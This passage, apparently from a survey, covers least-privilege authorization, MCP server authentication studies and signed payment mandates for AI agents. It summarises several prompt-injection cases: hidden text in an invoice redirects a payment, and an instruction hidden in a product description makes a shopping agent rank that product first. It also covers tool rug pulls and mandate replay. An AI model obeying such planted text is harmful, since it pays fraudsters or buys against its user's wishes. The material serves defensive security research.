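| SEAgent | People write rules about paths; a model proposes labels and people correct them | Runs | Someone labels a new payment tool "low sensitivity", and untrusted agents can use it |
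| Progent | A model writes a policy for each task; people can add fixed rules | Blocked | The policy omits the payee, and the agent can pay anyone |
| AGENTCAP | People write a policy for each application | Blocked | Someone marks invoice text as trusted, and the fraudster's account passes the check |

All three examples let an attack through, and by Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning such mistakes are harder to notice than wrongly refused payments.

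A correct rule can also become wrong when a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may begin to forward data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same, so a rule based on those would still allow it. They suggest describing what each tool can read, send and change, comparing that description with the approved policy, and updating the description whenever the tool changes. For an outside service whose code the company can't inspect, part of the description would have to come from test runs and monitoring.

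Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They would measure blocked attacks, wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and delay, as well as whether the mechanism works with existing access systems and preserves the audit record. SEAgent, Progent and AGENTCAP each report some of these measures, but for different tasks and models, so their attack rates can't be ranked together.

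### Permissions chosen to fit a plan

Many services already publish a list of OAuth scopes, which a company could use instead of writing rules from scratch. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take this approach. A broad scope often includes several narrower ones, and MiniScope uses this ordering to select permissions for the plan that an agent proposes. It does so with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. In a simple program of this kind, $x_s$ is 1 if the system grants scope $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_s$ is the cost assigned to that scope. The program minimizes

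$$\sum_s c_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S(t)} x_s \geq 1 \text{ for every tool call } t \text{ in the plan},$$

where $S(t)$ is the set of scopes that permit $t$. The costs make the program prefer narrow scopes, and the condition ensures that the plan can still run.

According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and cancels a session's tokens if the user withdraws the authorization behind them. Zhu and colleagues report that it adds a delay of 1% to 6% compared with an ordinary agent and grants fewer permissions than a language model does when it picks them. These results measure how much access the agent received and can't be compared with the share of attacks that succeeded.

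Like any system built on scopes, MiniScope can't grant permissions narrower than the scopes a service offers, so a single scope for all payments would still allow payments to a fraudster's account.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. For example, an agent might be able to get an invoice through access to either all of Maria's mail or all of her files. Neither includes the other, so somebody has to decide which disclosure matters less. Whoever sets the costs in MiniScope's cost model is making that decision and should know it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

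### Choosing a plan that needs less authority

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan, because an agent with a bad plan can receive too much access even if it gets only the permissions that plan requires. For example, an agent might send records to an outside service for a report that it could have prepared locally. Every permission it uses may be necessary for that plan, even though it could have produced the report without permission to send the records out.

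Let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, $G$ the permissions the user has granted, and $\Pi_q(g)$ the plans that achieve goal $g$ with at least quality $q$. The agent should look for a plan

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

Suppose Maria's company grants permission to read September's invoices, read the supplier register and pay registered suppliers less than 500 euros. The assistant could consider two plans:

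| Plan | Required permissions | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account printed on each invoice | Read the invoices; pay any account | No |
| Look up each supplier in the register and pay the account listed there | Read the invoices and the register; pay registered suppliers | Yes |

The second plan never uses the account number on the invoice, so there is nothing for the hidden text to replace. But the assistant has to read the register, which it doesn't need to do under the first plan. When plans trade one kind of access for another, Zhou and Zhang would present the acceptable ones with their trade-offs instead of calling one the smallest.

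Even when a new supplier is honest, no plan within the grant can pay its invoice. The assistant could ask for a limited extension of the grant, pay the other invoices and report this one as unpaid, or ask Maria what she wants. An agent may also need to explore before it knows which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting limited access for exploration, then treating any further access as a separate request.

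### Tools that stay hidden until the agent needs them

A language model can't choose a tool that its host program doesn't show it, but most host programs show every tool from the start. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) propose revealing a risky tool only when the next step of the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. An agent asked to summarize an email would not see the tool for sending one.

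Their method also prefers safer plans. It gives each plan a score and picks the lowest:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in \pi} \text{risk}(t).$$

Each step adds 1 to a plan's score, risk is rated 0, 1 or 4, and $\lambda$ sets how much risk counts. Lower scores are better. With the default $\lambda$ of 2, a plan with one high-risk step scores 9 and a plan with three low-risk steps scores 3. If risk didn't count, the plans would score 1 and 3, so the high-risk plan would be preferred.

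The score would not help Maria, however. The method rates any tool that transfers money as high risk, so both of her plans contain one high-risk step. Paying the printed account takes two steps and scores 10, while looking up the supplier first takes three and scores 11. The method would choose the plan the fraudster can exploit, because it assigns risk by tool, regardless of the payee.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested seven models on 80 tasks of their own, with three versions of an attack on each task. When the software showed whichever tool the plan needed next, without considering risk, 25% of attacks succeeded on every model. The rate was identical because of the benchmark's design, in which 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. With their method, no attacks succeeded, and the models still completed all the tasks that legitimately required a risky tool. When the attacker could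 forge the confirmation, 25% of attacks succeeded again.

This method hides tools but doesn't check how the agent uses the visible ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* found this gap in common agent frameworks. Hiding tools can reduce the number of dangerous calls that a system such as Progent has to check, but the system would still have to check the payment in Maria's task.

### Authority that arrives during the task

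Some permitted tool calls give the agent new authority. Suppose Maria's assistant is allowed to order a virtual payment card with a limit of 420 euros, and the bank mistakenly issues one with a limit of 5,000. The order satisfied every rule about the tool and its arguments, but the assistant now has more authority than anyone meant to grant.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend 20 dollars on a rented computer with read-only access. The payment, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential, which a check on the price would miss. A refund returns the money without cancelling the credential. A price check would also miss an agent that signs up for four free services when its task allows only one.

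Their design treats the result of such a call as unusable until a second check succeeds:

1. A broker outside the model receives the new resource and keeps it in quarantine.
2. Separate software asks the provider what the resource can actually do, instead of relying on what the agent ordered.
3. The broker compares this with the task's limits, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired.
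4. If the resource fits, the agent gets a reference to it that works only through the broker. The broker checks each later use as well.

Zhu and Wang prove several safety properties under stated assumptions, including that the resources an agent acquires can't give it more authority than it was originally granted. In tests with prepared sequences of events, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected it to Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Both harmless cases worked, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. These tests show that the software follows the design in the cases its developers chose, but they provide little evidence of how often agents acquire too much authority in practice.

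The assumptions are demanding. The provider must supply reliable information about what it delivered, and if it is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine. The raw credential must also never reach the agent. If the bank returned the card number in its reply to the assistant, the number would already be in the model's context, and quarantining the card afterwards would help only if the bank also refused payments that bypassed the broker.

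## Measured authentication of MCP tool servers

Checks on an agent's tool calls help only if the server behind each tool refuses requests that bypass those checks. If the company's payment server accepted orders from anyone, a fraudster could send it an order without going through Maria's assistant. Many agents reach their tools through MCP, and two studies from 2026 measured how MCP servers on the public internet check who is calling.

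### How MCP adopted OAuth

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, when developers mainly used it to connect an application to tools on the same computer. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods.

The March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update to OAuth. These rules required clients to use PKCE and recommended dynamic client registration.

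PKCE, or Proof Key for Code Exchange, protects the code that the user's browser brings back to the client after a login. Anyone who intercepts the code could try to exchange it for an access token. A program on a company's own server could prove its identity with a stored secret, but a desktop program can't keep one, because anybody can install a copy and extract it. With PKCE, the client makes up a random value $v$ for each login and at first sends only its hash, $h = H(v)$. When it later submits the code, it also reveals $v$, and the authorization server checks that

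$$H(v) = h.$$

Someone who has seen only the code and $h$ can't work out $v$.

An authorization server needs a record of each client and of where the browser may deliver that client's authorization codes. Developers traditionally register each client by hand, but an MCP client may connect to servers its developers have never heard of. Dynamic client registration lets the client submit its own name and delivery address and receive an identifier, with no person involved. Unless the server restricts registration, an attacker's program can do the same.

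In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to state which server each token is for. Parecki (2025), a co-author of one of the OAuth standards involved, noted that MCP servers also no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, because an authorization server would do both.

An audience-restricted token is issued for one server. Suppose Maria's assistant uses an invoice server and a payment server. An attacker who takes over the invoice server can copy the token the assistant sends there, but the payment server must reject it. This protection works only if the authorization server supports the restriction and the payment server checks it.

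### Replacing open registration

The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made dynamic registration optional and recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead. Under this method, described in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a document listing the client's name and permitted delivery addresses. The authorization server reads this document and accepts only those addresses. An attacker can also publish a document, but not at a well-known vendor's web address.

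The documents are less useful for programs on the user's computer, which often receive the code at a local address that other programs there can also use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the documents can't prevent impersonation in this case by themselves, and requires the authorization server to show the user where the code will go.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version of MCP on 28 July 2026, the day of its release. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version deprecates dynamic registration, though servers may still offer it. The earliest it could be removed is in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of deprecated features.

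The new version also requires clients to compare the sender named in a login response with the authorization server they contacted. This counters attacks in which a client is tricked into sending a malicious authorization server a code issued by a legitimate one. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that such attacks are more prevalent in MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

Authorization is still optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so a server that accepts anonymous requests over the web can conform fully to the protocol. The OAuth rules don't apply to servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the host. These servers take credentials from their environment, such as a key stored on the computer.

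### Tokens that gain scopes during a task

The current rules let an assistant ask for more authority partway through a task. If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes the request needs. The server may base this list on the arguments of the call, so the bank could require an extra scope for payments to new accounts. The assistant would then have to return to the authorization server, which could ask Maria to check the account.

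However, under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client should request new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. If Maria approved the extra scope for an honest new supplier in the morning, the assistant could still have it when the fraudulent invoice arrived in the afternoon. The token's authority grows during the task, unlike that of a macaroon, which can only be narrowed. The bank could avoid this by making the extra scope valid for one payment, but MCP doesn't require it to.

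### Which servers ask for a credential

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected devices and services. (They are not the Zhou and Zhang who wrote the access control survey.) The search produced 28,715 candidates, each an internet address and port. The team sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't a real MCP server.

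| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds one of the 3,233 open servers can call its tools. The potential harm depends on the tools, and some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, have no reason to require a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't report the sample's size.

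One open server gave access to more than 5,000 real customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake. This shows that open servers can expose private data, but the study gives no estimate of how many do.

The table also counts addresses rather than separate services, so a company that runs twenty copies of one server could appear twenty times. When the team later examined a subset of 1,118 servers, it removed 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of the same deployment.

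### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119 tested ones

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. They chose servers with dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. Most of those turned out to be unsuitable:

| Step | Number of servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Removed as duplicates | 387 |
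| Removed because they required no authentication | 32 |
| Removed because registration didn't actually exist | 50 |
| Removed because connections or tests failed | 207 |
| Removed because of strict company access controls | 316 |
| Removed because they replied without any action by the user | 7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The study tested about 5% of the servers with OAuth, and these weren't a random sample. It couldn't test the 316 with strict access controls, which were probably better protected than average.

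The team used the coding assistant VS Code Copilot as the client and recorded its traffic with each server. Their software looked for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server would reject them. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 as flaws. Every one of the 119 servers had at least one. (The paper's counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, a difference it doesn't explain.)

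The flaws fall into four categories, and one server can have several:

| Category | What the server does wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Lets anyone register any delivery address (114 servers), or accepts identifiers that nobody registered (12) | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients that can't keep secrets | Doesn't insist on proper PKCE (81), or doesn't show the user where the code will go (72) | 102 (85.7%) |
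| Common OAuth mistakes | Checks the delivery address poorly (28), accepts a code twice (6), or fails to tie a login response to its request with an unpredictable value (3) | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorization | Leaves out PKCE when connecting to another service (12), or trusts routing data that an attacker could change (7) | 18 (15.1%) |

The 96.6% figure covers only servers that offered dynamic registration, nearly all of which let anyone register any address. It doesn't show that 96.6% of all MCP servers with OAuth have this flaw. The other 1,310 advertised no dynamic registration, so they presumably can't have the flaw's most common form. The MCP specification recommended dynamic registration for most of 2025, and many developers may have turned it on without adding restrictions.

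An open registration endpoint alone isn't enough to take over an account. The attacker still has to get a user to follow a link and approve access. The approval page is the user's best chance to notice the attack, but 72 servers didn't show where the authorization code would go. PKCE doesn't help because it proves only that the same client started and finished the login, and in this attack that client belongs to the attacker.

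PKCE protects an honest client's authorization code from interception, but only if the authorization server requires it. MCP requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse authorization servers that don't advertise support for it. An attacker has no reason to follow those rules, so the authorization server has to reject requests without PKCE, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

OAuth security is also poor outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study of 100 OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it. In the MCP study, 68% of servers had missing or weak PKCE, but the two groups are too different for a close comparison.

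The MCP study led to nine CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven were for open registration and one was for the exposed customer records. The ninth was for a server that didn't require PKCE or properly check delivery addresses, so an attacker could have taken over accounts. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before gaining access to anyone else's.

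### When an MCP server is also a client

Of the 119 tested servers, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. Such a server has two roles. Suppose Maria's assistant uses MCP to call her company's accounting server, which places payment orders with the bank. The accounting server protects a resource that the assistant accesses, and it is also an ordinary client of the bank.

This can turn the accounting server into a confused deputy. The bank has one registration for the accounting server, whichever agents use it. Maria approves the connection once so that her assistant can make payments. If the accounting server later accepts an attacker's program as another client, it still connects to the bank under the same registration, and the bank may treat Maria's earlier approval as sufficient. The attacker's program could then access the company's account through the accounting server,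 which is authorized to use it.

MCP has two rules against this. An accounting server of this kind must get Maria's consent for each newly registered client before it sends her to the bank. It also must not forward the assistant's token to the bank. It must obtain a separate one, so that every token has one intended recipient.

Servers in this position must also track which user and client each login belongs to. Of the 81, 40 put this information in a value that passes through the user's browser, and seven accepted it after the researchers changed it. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the information on the server and sending only a meaningless reference to it.

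A confused deputy can occur without a malicious registration. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which found that MCP servers commonly save an authorization and reuse it for later tool calls, regardless of who makes them. In Maria's case, a colleague's agent could then make payments using her saved authorization, even though every login had worked correctly.

### Why a later study found 91.8% without OAuth

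In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026, using eleven sources that included software package registries, directories of MCP servers and internet-wide scanners. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and fully audited 414 of them. Of the audited servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

Padilla's figure includes servers that use fixed tokens or API keys, so it measures something different from Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%. Their comparable figure is 69.55%, the sum of two rows in their table.

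| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 live servers | 91.8% of 414 audited servers |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 live servers | 22.8% of 464 servers in one scan |

Padilla found a smaller share of open servers by the stricter measure. In the discussion section, Padilla nevertheless calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which the paper's own definition doesn't support. Some of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty, which left their servers open in practice, but Padilla doesn't count those servers.

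The selection of servers probably explains much of the remaining difference. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first greeting with an authentication error, which ruled out most that required a login from the start. This removed many of the best-protected servers and raised the share without OAuth, so I would not use the 91.8% as an estimate for MCP servers in general.

On the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, could run operating system commands without any credential. Such a tool could give a stranger control of the machine. One server can offer several of these tools, and Padilla did not run harmful commands to confirm what each could do.

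Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this partly to servers running on developers' laptops, in automated tests and in temporary previews, which fits Zhou and colleagues' impression that many open servers are demonstrations. This turnover does little to reduce the risk, because only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous had disappeared.

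Neither study can show whether the latest MCP rules, released in July, help. Zhou and colleagues' paper dates from May 2026, and Padilla's last scan was four days before the release.

### Tools that change after approval

OAuth lets a server check its callers, but callers can't use it to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. A server could offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change the description that the model reads. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Padilla's software tested for it by requesting each server's list of tools twice and comparing the results. It flagged 47 of the 414 audited servers, but this count also includes servers whose tool descriptions contained suspicious instructions from the start, and Padilla describes such counts as estimates.

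Signed tool definitions, as in the ETDI proposal, are meant to make such changes visible. If a developer signs each version of a tool's description, the host can detect a new version and ask Maria to approve the tool again. However, the signature doesn't cover the program behind the description, so it misses changes to that program, as do rules based on a tool's name and arguments.

### Servers that public scans can't reach

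Both studies cover only some of the servers that a stranger can find on the internet. Padilla cites a May 2026 count by the scanning company Censys of about 21,000 public MCP endpoints, far more than either study confirmed. Neither study covers servers on private company networks or those that run as local programs on a user's computer, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

Companies' internal servers may be better protected than public ones, because many sit behind a company login and have a security team responsible for them. They may also be less protected, if developers leave out authentication because they trust the firewall. The exposed customer database was supposed to be internal, and nothing else protected it once it became reachable from outside. An agent inside the network can also reach an unauthenticated internal server, so an attacker could use the server through prompt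 injection without getting past the firewall.

A company can learn more about its own servers than any public scan could. It can list them all, including the local ones, and send each server one request with no token, one with an expired token and one with a token meant for another server. All three requests should fail on any server that handles private data or takes actions. The company can also test whether one employee's token gives access to another's records, which neither study could do on other people's servers.

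## Signed mandates and spending limits for payments by agents

A payment server that checks every token still needs evidence of what the user agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence as mandates, which are signed records of an approved purchase or of the limits within which an agent may make one. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026. Google has also contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the standards body behind passkeys, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group.

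AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. All the required checks therefore run in ordinary software.

### Two mandates for one purchase

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to buy a document scanner for the office. If she is there to approve the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has it run as follows:

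1. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout that states the items and the price.
2. The assistant drafts a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows Maria the details. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
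4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same purchase and takes the payment.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash ties the two mandates to the purchase. If $C$ is the signed checkout, both mandates contain

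$$h = H(C).$$

If anyone changes the price or swaps the scanner for another model, the hash changes and the mandates no longer match. The Payment Mandate also states the amount, the payee and the payment method, but not the items, so it doesn't reveal to the wallet what Maria bought. The shop's signature must contain a random element, because otherwise the wallet could identify the items by hashing likely carts until one gave $h$.

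AP2 allows two arrangements for the signature in step 3. Maria can sign with her own key, which an outside issuer vouches for, or the assistant's vendor can sign after its software has obtained her approval. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but its signature proves only that the vendor's software signed, which is the same weakness noted earlier in South and colleagues' design.

### When the user is away

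If Maria would rather have the assistant wait for a sale and buy the scanner overnight, she signs open mandates, which state limits instead of a finished purchase. The assistant later uses its own key to sign closed mandates for the actual purchase.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs if Maria is present | Who signs if she is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted shops and items | Not used | Maria |
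| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payees and payment methods | Not used | Maria |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The exact cart | Maria | The assistant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, payee and payment method | Maria | The assistant |

In simplified form, Maria's open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
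    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Shop A", "Shop B"] }
  ],
  "cnf": "the assistant's public key"
}
```

The maximum is in cents, so the assistant may spend up to 400 euros. Under the last entry, only the holder of the assistant's key can use the mandate. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open one, and whoever checks the pair must compare the purchase with every limit. A checker that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed, and can ask Maria to approve the purchase herself.

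This limits the damage a hijacked assistant can do. Hidden text on a product page could make it buy the most expensive scanner in a permitted shop, but it could not buy from a third shop or spend more than 400 euros. Maria could also list the acceptable models. For her September invoices, limiting payments to existing suppliers would block the fraudster's account, although bank transfers are still only planned for AP2. Because the assistant drafts the limits, Maria still has to notice any that are missing, as with South and colleagues' generated policies.

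The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for one purchase in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it doesn't specify a unit for a total budget across several purchases. If one program writes a budget of 1,000 euros in cents and another reads the number as euros, the budget becomes 100,000 euros.

### Published attacks on AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs without an attack, the agent ranked sensible products first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of them, this ranking clearly went against the user's stated wishes. The user still had to approve the cart, so these runs show that an attacker can control the recommendation,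 but not that the user would have paid.

In a second attack, a malicious user asked for other people's stored data and got some in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The leak came from the team's own credentials agent, which used a model to decide whose data to return. A program that checked the user's identity before each lookup would have prevented it, with or without AP2.

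*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 across five ways of deploying the protocol, and rates eight of them high in at least one deployment. Nobody had published a complete AP2 system, so the team built its own and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight. In each, the attacker manipulates the product data, tool results or messages from which the agent prepares the mandates, without needing to forge a signature. The mandates then correctly record a purchase the user didn't want. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but the team built the system it attacked and so partly chose its weaknesses.

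*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in Google's sample code for version 0.2. The researchers confirmed one on a running merchant server, which answered an unauthenticated client, and established the others by examining the code. In one of these, the code checks that a payment token is unused in one step and marks it as used in another, so two simultaneous requests can both succeed. The code is a demonstration with simulated payment companies, and no money was at risk. But developers copy sample code, and this mistake is easy to miss in testing because it appears only when two requests overlap.

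### Making an authorization work only once

A valid signature and an unexpired date don't show whether somebody has already used a mandate. An attacker might find one in a log and submit it again, or the agent's own software might resend it after an error. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), describes a verifier that sits between agents and merchants and adds two checks to prevent such reuse.

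For the first, the mandate contains a hash of its intended context:

$$H_{\text{ctx}} = \text{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{scope}),$$

where $\|$ joins the values together. The verifier computes the hash again from the request it has received and rejects the request if the two differ. For the second, each mandate contains a nonce, a value meant for a single use. The verifier records the nonce only if its list doesn't contain it yet, and does so in one indivisible step. If two copies arrive at the same moment, only one can succeed.

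The team simulated agents paying a mock merchant and switched the checks on and off:

| Checks, besides signature and expiry | Same request sent again | Mandate redirected to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nonce only | Blocked | Accepted |
| Context only | Accepted | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

These results follow almost directly from the design and are mainly useful for showing that neither check can replace the other. A nonce doesn't help if the attacker redirects a mandate before its first use. At 10,000 requests per second, the complete verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 1.2 milliseconds for the two new checks.

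Lan and colleagues' estimate of the memory needed to store nonces is too low. They report a peak of about 12 megabytes and conclude that the list stops growing as the verifier keeps nonces for longer. But their test lasted only ten seconds, so it could not produce more than 100,000 nonces. With their proposed 60-second window, the list would hold 600,000 nonces and need about 72 megabytes. A computer can easily store that, but an overnight mandate requires keeping nonces for much longer.

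The window also briefly allows replays if the issuing computer's clock runs ahead of the verifier's. If it is five seconds ahead and the agent uses the mandate at once, the verifier deletes the nonce after 60 seconds but accepts the mandate for 65, so a copy would work in the last five. Keeping each nonce until its mandate expires would prevent this.

Version 0.2 of AP2 makes the agent's side mainly responsible for preventing the reuse of mandates. Unless Maria has allowed repeated purchases, the assistant's software must not use an open mandate again until it has a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The wallet, card network and processor may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A company that relies on AP2 should therefore ask its wallet provider whether it refuses overlapping mandates.

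### One permitted purchase and two sub-agents

Maria wants one scanner. To save time, her assistant sends one sub-agent to each of two shops and gives each sub-agent permission to buy one scanner for up to 400 euros. Both find a good offer and buy. Each sub-agent stayed within its permission, and neither permission was broader than Maria's, so attenuation worked. The company still has two scanners, because narrowing each permission doesn't limit what the sub-agents can buy in total.

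The limit needs a single record that both sub-agents must use. A record alone isn't enough if the software reads it and updates it in separate steps:

| Moment | Separate steps | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sub-agent A reads that nobody has bought a scanner | Sub-agent A reserves the purchase |
| 2 | Sub-agent B reads the same | Sub-agent B asks for a reservation and is refused |
| 3 | A buys a scanner | A buys a scanner |
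| 4 | B buys a scanner | B reports that it bought nothing |

An atomic reservation checks the limit and claims part of it in one indivisible step. Let $L$ be the limit, $S$ the amount already spent, $R$ the amount reserved for orders in progress and $x$ the new order. The software accepts the order only if

$$S + R + x \leq L,$$

and adds $x$ to $R$ before it considers another request. When the purchase succeeds, it moves $x$ from $R$ to $S$. When the purchase definitely fails, it subtracts $x$ from $R$. For Maria's scanner, the limit is one purchase as well as 400 euros, and the software has to reserve both.

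AP2's budget limit requires a running total, but that total covers only purchases under the same open mandate. If each sub-agent had its own open mandate, their totals would be separate. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover passing mandates between agents. The code that holds the assistant's signing key is a sensible place to make the reservation, since every closed mandate has to pass through it. This works if the sub-agents have no signing keys or company cards of their own.

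### A timeout is not a refusal

If sub-agent A sends its order and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the shop accepted the order. If the software releases A's reservation against the shared limit, sub-agent B may buy a second scanner. If it keeps the reservation, Maria may end up without a scanner.

A stable operation identifier makes it safe to retry an order. The software creates the identifier before the first attempt, stores it with the reservation and sends it with every retry. A shop that supports such identifiers records the outcome for each one. If it has already accepted the order, it returns the original confirmation instead of selling a second scanner.

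Each purchase needs one identifier that stays the same across retries. If a language model makes up a new one for each retry, or an agent loses the old one when it restarts, the shop can't recognize the duplicate. The reservation is still necessary because an identifier used at Shop A doesn't prevent a purchase at Shop B.

Lan and colleagues' nonce is less helpful when a reply is lost. The verifier would reject the second request as a replay, which prevents a double purchase but doesn't show whether the first request succeeded. The verifier also uses up the nonce before it forwards the order, so if the shop then fails, Maria has to authorize the purchase again.

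An automatic time limit on reservations is dangerous for the same reason. If the software releases the money after ten minutes, the first order may still go through after that. It is safer to give the closed mandate an expiry time, which AP2 permits but doesn't require. Once the mandate has expired and the shop confirms that it accepted no order under that identifier, the software can release the reservation. If the shop can't tell whether it accepted an order, a person has to find out. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that checking the original call can't resolve such cases, because a sub-agent may continue working after its parent has changed the plan.

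### One record of authority for employees and agents

Companies already limit what employees may spend, usually in accounting or banking software that agents don't use. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Authority Protocol, which would check spending by both employees and agents against the same record. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company developing the protocol.

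The record states who may act for the company, for what purpose and up to what amount. An agent has no authority of its own and can only use part of what a person or the company has granted it. Suppose the record lets Maria pay existing suppliers up to 5,000 euros, and she grants her assistant up to 500. For each payment:

1. The software computes a hash of the exact payment, including the payee's account and the amount.
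2. A rules engine checks the current record, the assistant's grant and any approvals the payment needs.
3. The software reserves the amount atomically.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for a short time, and only for this payment.
5. An adapter in front of the bank or card network uses up the credential as it submits the payment.

The second step uses the record as it stands at that moment. If the company lowered Maria's limit to 300 euros this morning, the assistant should be unable to pay 420 this afternoon, even though her grant still allows 500. The assistant also couldn't pay the fraudulent invoice on its own, because the grant doesn't cover new payees. A person with authority would have to approve the exact payment with a biometric check. That person could still be Maria, and she might approve it because the invoice looks plausible.

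The reservation comes before the credential, so two sub-agents can't both receive a credential for the same money. But the adapter must be the only way to pay, because a sub-agent with a company card stored in its browser could buy the second scanner without asking for a credential.

Despite its title, the paper describes an architecture and reports no experiments or formal proofs. ChainIT's own payment platform is "intended" to enforce the credentials. The ten conditions for a payment are sensible, and the reasoning about simultaneous requests is correct. But nobody has published measurements of how the system behaves under load or how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

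### What the card networks are building

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, covers an earlier step in a purchase. An approved agent signs its web requests to a shop, so the shop can tell it apart from a bot that copies prices or tests stolen cards. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that the user wanted this scanner. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together.

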